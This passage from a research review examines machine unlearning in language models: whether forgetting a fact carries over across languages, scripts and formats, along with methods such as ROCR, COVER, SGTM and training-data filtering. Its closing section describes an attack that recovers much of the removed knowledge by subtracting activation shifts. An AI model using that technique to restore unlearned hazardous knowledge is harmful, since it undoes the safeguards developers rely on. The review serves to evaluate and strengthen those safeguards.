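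"I don't know" training seems to beat the other three standard methods on simple questions. But it reduced correct answers about facts the model was meant to keep almost as much as about facts it was meant to forget, so it mostly taught the model to refuse questions.

The multiple-choice figures understate the forgetting, because a model that has lost a fact completely will still pick the right letter sometimes. If each question has four options, gradient ascent removed 31% of the probability above chance, compared with 20% without this adjustment. That is still well below the 49% for fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts.

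General damage to a model can make forgetting look stronger than it is. In Mistral 7B, the unlearning method NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for facts it was meant to remove, and by 72% for facts it was meant to keep. On multiple-choice questions, the drop was only 4%.

### Redirecting a name

The same paper proposes Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), which makes the model treat one person's name as another's. It edits a single MLP layer, much as ROME does:

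1. Average the layer's key for "Stephen King" over five sentences.
2. Collect the model's internal state for a replacement, such as Donald Trump, and calculate a new output for the layer, *v*<sub>new</sub> = *v*<sub>old</sub> + (*h*<sub>Trump</sub> − *h*<sub>King</sub>), where *h* is the state for each name.
3. Change the weights so that King's key produces this output, using only directions that leave the layer's output for ordinary Wikipedia text unchanged.

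When asked where King's family settled when he was 11, the edited model answered Queens, New York. An edit takes 21 seconds, while DPO takes up to 40 minutes. Replacements that were well known and of the same kind worked slightly better than obscure people or an avocado.

ROCR removed more than the other methods in every format on Llama 3, though not on Mistral. Its results still depend heavily on the format, with a fall of 71% on questions and 24% on multiple choice. It also replaces the whole person, so a developer couldn't use it to remove Tandove's birthplace but keep her novels, and it makes the model generate false statements about her. Because the edit is triggered by her name, it may not affect a question that omits it, such as "Which novelist was born in Aveiro in 1961?"

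### Reversed and indirect questions

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested unlearning with direct, reversed and indirect questions. One topic is the Challenger space shuttle disaster, for which they chose 25 facts. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reversed question gives the number and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question asks for the number but mentions only "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of them.

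They unlearned the topic in Llama 3.2 3B, first with an older dataset and then with their own, SUITE, which adds reversed questions and a more carefully chosen retain set. This many of the 25 facts remained:

| Method | Older data: direct | Older data: direct or indirect | Older data: reversed | SUITE: direct | SUITE: direct or indirect | SUITE: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 23 | 23 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 25 |
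| Gradient difference | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NPO | 4 | 7 | 23 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| RMU | 1 | 20 | 25 | 2 | 17 | 24 |

RMU would look almost perfect if it were tested only on direct questions. It may disturb the model's internal states only when a question names the disaster.

The reversed questions are weaker evidence than the indirect ones because they state the fact. A model can name Challenger if it remembers only that the shuttle broke apart after liftoff, even if it has lost the number of seconds. But *GONE* also shows less forgetting on reversed questions than on direct ones. On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 0.64 for forgetting on direct questions and 0.21 on reversed ones, where 1 is complete forgetting. Both scores were below 0.10 before unlearning.

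Adding reversed questions to the unlearning data nearly eliminated the problem for NPO, even though the test used new wordings. The gain was smaller for indirect questions, which neither dataset contained. The number of facts that direct or indirect questions could still recover fell from 7 to 3 with NPO and from 20 to 17 with RMU. These results cover one topic and one small model, and the better retain set may account for some of the gain.

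*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used to unlearn scientific claims but far fewer on differently worded ones. Models seemed to forget more on true/false questions and on questions that pair an assertion with a reason than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. However, the assertion questions are a poor measure of forgetting, because models often judged both statements correctly and failed only to say whether the reason explained the assertion.

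### The same words in another script

The Hindi example from Skow and colleagues, in which unlearning with questions in Latin letters barely affected the answer to the same question in Hindi script, comes from a larger experiment with 16 runs on two model families. The experiment tested 318 facts, always with answers in Hindi script. Because the language stays the same, it isolates the effect of script better than a comparison of English with Russian does.

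Unlearning lowered the likelihood of the correct answer more when the test used the same script as the unlearning than when it used the other script. The additional factor averaged about 420 with SimNPO and 3,900 with RMU on a logarithmic scale (6.05 and 8.26 in natural logarithms). Differences this large could arise even if unlearning removed a fair amount in the other script, provided it pushed the answers far below the retain-only reference model's level in the script it used. The averages therefore don't show how often a fact survives as well as it did in the single example.

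Skow and colleagues also reworded English questions in up to 25 ways, one of which leaves the question unchanged. They had enough data to rank nine types by how often each gave the correct answer a higher likelihood than another type did:

| Type of rewording | Comparisons won before unlearning | After unlearning with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb (such as "can" or "might") | 77.7% | 67.6% |
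| Main and subordinate clauses rearranged | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Question turned into a request or statement | 53.7% | 58.1% |

After unlearning, models in all three families recalled the most when a question's modal verb was changed. But the advantage of these questions was already larger before unlearning, so unlearning didn't create it. Their ranking is also based on only 28 questions.

### How the model first learned the fact

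The training text also affects how easily a model loses a fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught three models 862 facts about 100 invented people. Some copies of the models learned each fact from one sentence, some from three wordings, and some from short biographies that mixed several facts.

The researchers then unlearned 100 of the facts with two methods. One was gradient ascent. The other, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model intensively on the unwanted facts and subtracts the resulting change in the weights:

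$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}}-\theta).$$

A larger α removes more. For each method, they plotted the share of retained knowledge that was left against the share of target knowledge that was left, and measured the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that both disappeared at the same rate, and 1 means that the target facts disappeared without any loss elsewhere. Averaging the published scores over the three models gives:

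| How the model learned the facts | Average score |
|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.61 |
| Three wordings per fact | 0.64 |
| Biographies that mix facts to remove with facts to keep | 0.52 |
| The same biographies, but removing everything about 12 people | 0.57 |
| Biographies made of separate sentences, one per fact | 0.61 |

The last row leaves out the runs that used the exact training text for unlearning.

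Training a model on several wordings of a fact made the fact slightly easier to unlearn. Wu and colleagues emphasise that training on several wordings matched or beat training on single sentences in 44 of 48 comparisons, which include tests on the fictional authors in TOFU. These comparisons come from 24 experiments, each scored in two ways, and one of the scores favours models that knew the facts better before unlearning.

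This result seems to conflict with the language experiments, where models that had learned a fact in several languages tended to keep it after unlearning in one. Perhaps learning a fact in several English wordings strengthens a single record of it, while learning it in different languages can create separate records. A table row or a line of code could either strengthen an existing record or create a separate one.

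The biographies made a bigger difference. When facts to remove and facts to keep shared a passage, unlearning erased both at nearly the same rate. TOFU avoids this problem because its tests remove all the facts about an author, so good results there may not apply to a developer who wants to remove only Tandove's birthplace. If the same holds for structured data, a fact learned from a standalone triple should be easier to remove than one learned from a table row full of other details, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

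### Outdated programming interfaces

Some research on unlearning concerns code. Software libraries change their application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of functions they offer to programmers. In PyTorch, for example, `torch.linalg.norm` has replaced `torch.norm`, but models trained on old programs still suggest the old function.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, used eight methods to remove outdated functions from three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a real piece of code and asked for five completions. If at least one completion used an outdated function, they kept that piece of code. They used about half of these pieces for unlearning and the rest for testing.

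Gradient difference gave the best balance between forgetting and preserving general programming ability, which hardly changed. It lowered the share of completions with an outdated function from about 31% to 4%, both in the code used for unlearning and in the new code, so forgetting carried over well from one program to another.

Unlearning worked less well for some functions. In Qwen2.5-Coder, 21% of completions for the SciPy library still used outdated functions in the new code, compared with 2% for TensorFlow. Functions that became outdated only after a model's training data ended were also harder to remove. They remained in 16% of StarCoder2's completions and 12% of DeepSeek-Coder's, compared with 3% and 2% for functions that were already outdated. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models had learned the functions as correct usage. The comparison covers only three such functions for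 StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder.

The study didn't test whether the models could still explain the functions in prose, such as what `torch.norm` does or what replaced it. All of its forgetting tests required code. Its definition of success only requires the model to stop writing the old function, and a programmer who maintains old software might want the model to still be able to explain it. The changes inside the models were mostly in the later layers, which weakly suggests that unlearning changed what the models write more than it removed the underlying information.

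### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have unlearned a fact in prose and then tested for it as a triple, table, JSON record or line of code, or the reverse. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether unlearning carries over between forms. Studies that use triples rarely treat them as a form of text. GONE turns its Wikidata triples into questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts before unlearning them. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses triples that GPT-4.1 extracts from answers to specify what to remove, but does not train the model on them.

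Research on models that process images offers a design to copy. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers trained one model on images and another on written descriptions, then tested unlearning on each model with each kind of data. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on images and descriptions when unlearning used the kind of data the model was trained on, but unequally when it used the other kind. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) uses two questions for each fact triple, identical except that one names the subject and the other shows a picture of it.

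The same approach could work for text formats:

| Part of the experiment | Design |
|---|---|
| Facts | 200 invented people with ten facts each: 20 people to remove, 160 to keep and 20 for practice |
| Learning | Five models, which learn the first two groups from sentences, triples, table rows, Python dictionaries or all four |
| Unlearning | Five separate runs on each model, with the facts in one of the four forms or in all of them |
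| Testing | Every unlearned model in all four forms, with new wordings and layouts |
| Reference | For each of the five models, a copy trained without the 20 people in any form |

That makes 25 unlearned models and 100 values of residual access for each unlearning method. Every model should be trained on the practice people in all four forms, so that each kind of request is familiar. Each fact should appear equally often in every form. Each record should contain only one fact, because otherwise the effect of a table could not be separated from the effect that Wu and colleagues found when facts are mixed.

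In the models that learned from a single form, a fact that survived in another form would show that unlearning made too narrow a change, because these models have no separately learned copies. The model that learned from all four forms needs a second reference, trained on everything except the sentences about the 20 people. Suppose that, after unlearning with sentences, the likelihood of "Aveiro" in a dictionary is 0.70. If it is 0.05 in the reference trained without any text about Tandove and 0.72 in the one trained on the other three forms, the fact has survived, but unlearning had about the same effect as deleting the sentences from the training data. A likelihood of 0.95 after unlearning would mean that it had less effect than deleting them.

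A similar experiment could settle the question about programming interfaces. Researchers would invent a library, describe some of its functions only in prose and show others only in code, then unlearn them in one form and test them in the other. Skow and colleagues produced 287 unlearned models for their study of languages, so neither experiment would be unusually large.

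## Which removal methods reach more languages and formats, and at what cost?

If unlearning Mirela Tandove's birthplace in English leaves the Hindi answer intact, a developer can unlearn it in Hindi too, or in every language the model handles. Wider removal either damages more of the facts the model should keep or deletes more harmless text. Researchers have measured this trade-off mainly for languages. For tables, triples and code, they have made proposals but reported almost no results.

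### Unlearning in every language

Skow and colleagues tested this with their nine models that had learned TOFU's facts in six languages. They used SimNPO to unlearn some of the facts in English alone, in three languages or in all six, again stopping at equal forgetting, and then asked questions in all six:

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that reveal a removed fact in full | Gibberish answers about removed facts | Fall in the likelihood of correct answers about retained facts |
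|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Skow and colleagues conclude that using every language does more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in many languages. The table supports only part of this. Using every language damaged retained facts more than using the best three did, but no more than using English alone, and the researchers picked the best three after seeing the results. Gibberish became over five times as common, but these figures cover only answers about the removed facts. They don't show whether the model also produces gibberish on other subjects, which would be a much bigger problem.

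Hwang and colleagues used μ²-Bench to compare standard methods with LingTea, which Choi and colleagues designed for multilingual unlearning. LingTea ranked first in 72 of 84 comparisons in the held-out languages. Hwang and colleagues also found little damage to the models' general abilities, as scores on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, stayed about the same.

LingTea's effect depended heavily on the model. In one setup, the models learned and unlearned facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans. In the held-out languages, LingTea reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 41% to 16%, while the best of the other methods reduced it to 33%. LingTea reduced Gemma 3 12B's accuracy only from 80% to 71%. On Qwen, LingTea also removed far more than the other methods in the four training languages, so its lead in the held-out languages may come from stronger forgetting overall.

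### Choosing a few languages with COVER

Translating every deletion request into every language takes a lot of work, so Skow and colleagues also developed COVER, which picks a few languages from which forgetting should spread to the rest. It chooses them by measuring how well the model matches harmless questions with their translations, so it doesn't need the facts that are to be removed.

Take a harmless question *i* in a source language *s* and its translation in a target language *t*. The *similarity margin* is

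$$\delta_{s\to t}(i)=\mathrm{sim}(i_s,i_t)-\max_{j\ne i}\,\mathrm{sim}(i_s,j_t),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the model's internal states at the end of each question, averaged over the layers. The second term is the similarity to the closest *wrong* question in the target language. Subtracting it matters because even unrelated questions have fairly similar states. If an English question has a similarity of 0.9 with its Spanish translation and 0.6 with the closest other Spanish question, the margin is 0.3.

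Averaging over the questions gives a margin *M*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> for each pair of languages. The *coverage* of a set of source languages *S* is then

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t},$$

where *T* contains the languages outside the set. Each of them counts only its best match among the sources.

Suppose a developer can unlearn Tandove's birthplace in two of three candidate languages (English, Spanish and Hindi) and also wants to remove it in Italian and Urdu. The margins, invented for this example, are:

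| Source | To English | To Spanish | To Hindi | To Italian | To Urdu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Spanish | 0.3 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Hindi | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

Spanish and English have the highest averages, but they make the worst pair:

- English and Spanish leave Hindi (0.1), Italian (0.4) and Urdu (0.1), for a coverage of 0.20.
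- English and Hindi leave Spanish (0.3), Italian (0.3) and Urdu (0.4), for a coverage of 0.33.
- Spanish and Hindi leave English (0.3), Italian (0.4) and Urdu (0.4), for a coverage of 0.37.

The developer should choose Spanish and Hindi. English adds little to Spanish because both are close to the same languages.

The full version of COVER combines this coverage score with five related figures, such as the score of the worst-covered language, using weights learned from 180 earlier unlearning results.

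### How much COVER helps

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on two new sets of TOFU facts, choosing three languages from English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. They compared it with "uniform selection", the average over all 20 possible choices of three, which is what a developer could expect from choosing at random. The table shows the mean residual access in the three languages not used:

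| Model and set of facts | Uniform selection | COVER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2% | 28.5% | 27.3% |
| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6% | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3, A | 49.9% | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3, B | 47.1% | 40.9% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2, A | 48.7% | 44.9% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.2, B | 49.9% | 42.4% | 15.0% |

COVER beat a random choice of languages in every case, but the models still kept 27% to 45% of their access to the facts in the other languages. The smallest gain, 3.8 points, is uncertain because the standard deviation was 6.9 points across five orderings of the training data. For those facts, reusing the three languages that had worked best for an earlier request gained 11.3 points.

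Using more languages reduced residual access more than choosing them well did. In an earlier stage of the study, with nine models and one run for each choice of languages, average residual access in the unused languages was 82% after unlearning in one language, 59% after two and 36% after three. Adding a third language at random therefore lowered residual access by about 23 points, while COVER's choices lowered it by 4 to 11.

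The gains were smaller on real text. Skow and colleagues used 100 news documents that people had translated into eight languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Vietnamese. When prompts began at the start of a document, COVER reduced residual access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen relative to uniform selection. For prompts from the middle of a document, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%. The models were also less accurate at reproducing the documents they were meant to keep. Aya scored 5.6 points lower and Qwen 1.8 points lower on a 100-point measure of text overlap.

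COVER can only choose among languages, and nobody seems to have tried it on formats. In principle, researchers could use the margin to compare a sentence with the matching table row or line of code, and the result would suggest whether to add tables or code to the forget set.

### Training a part of the model to be deleted

Unlearning requires finding knowledge that training has already spread through the weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead presents *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM), which directs unwanted knowledge into a small part of the model chosen in advance, then deletes that part after training.

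They tested it by trying to remove all knowledge of Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they set aside 1 of 32 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 MLP units. The model treated three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Text marked as Spanish | Changes only the removable part |
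| Text marked as English (a quarter of the English) | Trains the rest of the model with the removable part switched off |
| Unmarked text | Can change all the weights, as in ordinary training |

The second rule teaches the model to manage English without the removable part. At the end, the researchers set that part's weights to zero.

They also left some of the Spanish unmarked, as if a filter had missed it. In one run, this was 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and just 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The *leakage* was therefore

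$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

With up to 40% of the Spanish text unmarked, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2%. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. A data filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens, a leakage of 100%.

SGTM works even when some Spanish text is unmarked, because the removable part of the model soon specialises in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients for unmarked Spanish text and found that this text also mostly changed the removable part.

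This made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unmarked, SGTM's final English score was about what a model trained on filtered data had reached after 80% of its training. In a second experiment, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the loss was equivalent to 5% or 6% of the computing power used in training. SGTM removed more biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than a filter that deleted all articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model and the filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn the biology, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU.

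### Would SGTM catch a missed copy of a fact?

The unmarked Spanish text is like the copies of Tandove's birthplace that a search misses. If SGTM worked as well for single facts, a developer could mark the copies they found, and the model would also store what it learned from the rest in its removable part.

But a language is much easier to separate than a fact. Almost every Spanish sentence contains Spanish words, so the model can easily send Spanish text to the same part of the model, while a sentence about Tandove's birthplace looks much like any other sentence about a novelist.

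Shilov and colleagues also chose the unmarked Spanish at random, so it was the same kind of text as the marked Spanish, but the copies a search misses are usually different from those it finds. A developer might mark the English sentences and miss the Spanish sentence and the table row. Since models can learn the same fact separately in different languages, the removable part might absorb the English sentences while the rest of the model learns the fact from the Spanish sentence and the table row. Testing this would require marking facts in one language or format but not in another, which no published experiment appears to have done.

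Newer work applies the same idea to narrower targets and larger models. *LACUNA* (2026) uses gradient masking to write personal information into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, to test whether unlearning methods find those weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a related method to remove unwanted behaviour in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

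SGTM also doesn't help with a deletion request that arrives after training, because masking can stop new text from adding knowledge to the ordinary weights but doesn't remove what is already there. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move existing hazardous knowledge into removable parts. On its measure of the knowledge left behind, SGTM's masking rule alone scored 68.4% and the full method 64.3%, so most of the knowledge stayed where it was.

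### What researchers have measured about wider filtering

A developer who filters the training data could also search more widely. The best evidence is on matching entities by identity instead of by name. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia with its Wikidata number. They combined three sources:

- Links that Wikipedia's editors had added.
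- A program that decides from the context which entity a name refers to, such as whether "Buffalo" means the city or the football team.
- A program that connects words such as "he" and "the team" to the names they stand for.

In a sample of 1,000 entities, searching by number found more correct passages than searching by name for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the kind of name search. At least 97% of the passages found by number were about the right entity. Adding aliases to a name search made it worse, because many aliases also refer to other things. In the worst case, only 27% of the results were correct.

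The third source could help with facts spread over two sentences, which the name search in the Persian experiment missed. A filter that links "he" to the person named earlier could delete the second sentence. A Wikidata number is also the same in every language, so in principle one query could find Tandove in English text, Russian text and a database. But Gottesman and colleagues labelled only English text, and they did not test removal by deleting text and retraining a model. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took eight advanced GPUs five days. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 1,000 GPUs almost four months, so a developer would probably have to narrow the text down first with a search that takes less compute.

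Developers already use classifiers across languages, but for purposes other than removing facts. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model. Its developers used XLM-R to turn documents in nine languages into vectors, trained a toxicity classifier for each language, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. A program can find these details in a French letter or a Python file because they follow fixed patterns, which a fact such as a birthplace does not.

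*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends English classifiers to other languages with machine translation and multilingual vectors, which is close to translating text before classifying it. These classifiers select good training text, and their results vary by language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), one Arabic classifier seemed to do worse than no filtering. A quality filter can be useful even if it misses many bad pages, but a removal filter can fail if it misses a few copies.

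### Databases and code

Checking databases and code is still only a proposal, and no one has published a measurement of how much it lowers a model's recall. For databases, it should be precise and take little work. In a Wikidata export, a program can look up Tandove's number and the code for "place of birth" and delete that one statement, keeping her birth year and novels. In a table or JSON file, it can empty one field. Code is harder because it may build the record from several files, and deleting a value can leave an example that no longer runs.

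### Losing innocent text

Facts in ordinary prose are rarely in separate fields, so a broader search deletes more text that the developer wanted to keep. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, the broader search deleted about 14 times as much text as the narrower one.

Deleting training text to remove a fact can also remove other knowledge, and how much depends on who the fact is about. If a private person appears on 40 web pages, a developer can delete all 40 and hardly affect the model. Deleting every sentence about a famous novelist would also remove information about her books, her influence and parts of other people's lives. For her, a developer may have to delete only statements of the fact and accept that the model could still infer it from the remaining text.

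Classifiers that filter out whole subjects also remove harmless text. Shilov and colleagues point out that only 44% of the text flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' filter is hazardous, and that the filter removed over 8% of the training data.

Deleting smaller pieces of text reduces the loss of other abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents gave a better balance between removing a subject and keeping those abilities, and that it worked better as models grew. For Tandove, this would mean cutting "Aveiro" from a biography and keeping the other paragraphs. However, the experiments targeted broad areas of knowledge, and such a filter still has to recognise the fact in every language and format.

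### What a developer can justify today

Before training, a developer can justify deleting the fact's exact entries from databases and tables, then searching for the names in every script where they are likely to appear. For a little-known person, deleting every passage the search finds makes sense. These steps require few resources, but the model may still guess the answer. SGTM is worth testing for broad subjects such as hazardous biology, but there isn't enough evidence to rely on it for single facts.

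Unlearning a fact in English alone after training is hard to defend for a model that people use in other languages. On current evidence, three languages are a reasonable minimum. They should cover more than one script and include the language in which the model probably learned the fact, if the developer knows it. Removing only the part of the weights that languages share looked promising in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, but finding that part required the facts in every language. The forget set should also contain the fact as a table row, a triple and a line of code. Nobody has measured how much this helps, but it adds little work for a single fact.

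The developer should then test both removed and retained facts in every language that matters to the model's users. This includes languages left out of the unlearning, where Shao and colleagues found heavy damage to retained facts.

Good results on these tests show only that the model rarely gives the fact when asked in the tested ways, and the fact may still be there. Xiang and colleagues made a copy of a model unlearn a different set of authors in English and measured how its internal states shifted. They then subtracted that shift from the states of the model that had unlearned the target authors. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and it partly worked in other languages too. The researchers tuned the strength of the change on the removed facts, so these figures are close to the most that this technique could recover.

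Such an attack requires access to the model's internal states. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent that access and block answers that contain the fact. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can try the attack, and nobody can recall the copies. If the fact is so dangerous that even partial recovery would be unacceptable, the developer should retrain the model without the text containing the fact before publishing the weights, or not publish them.
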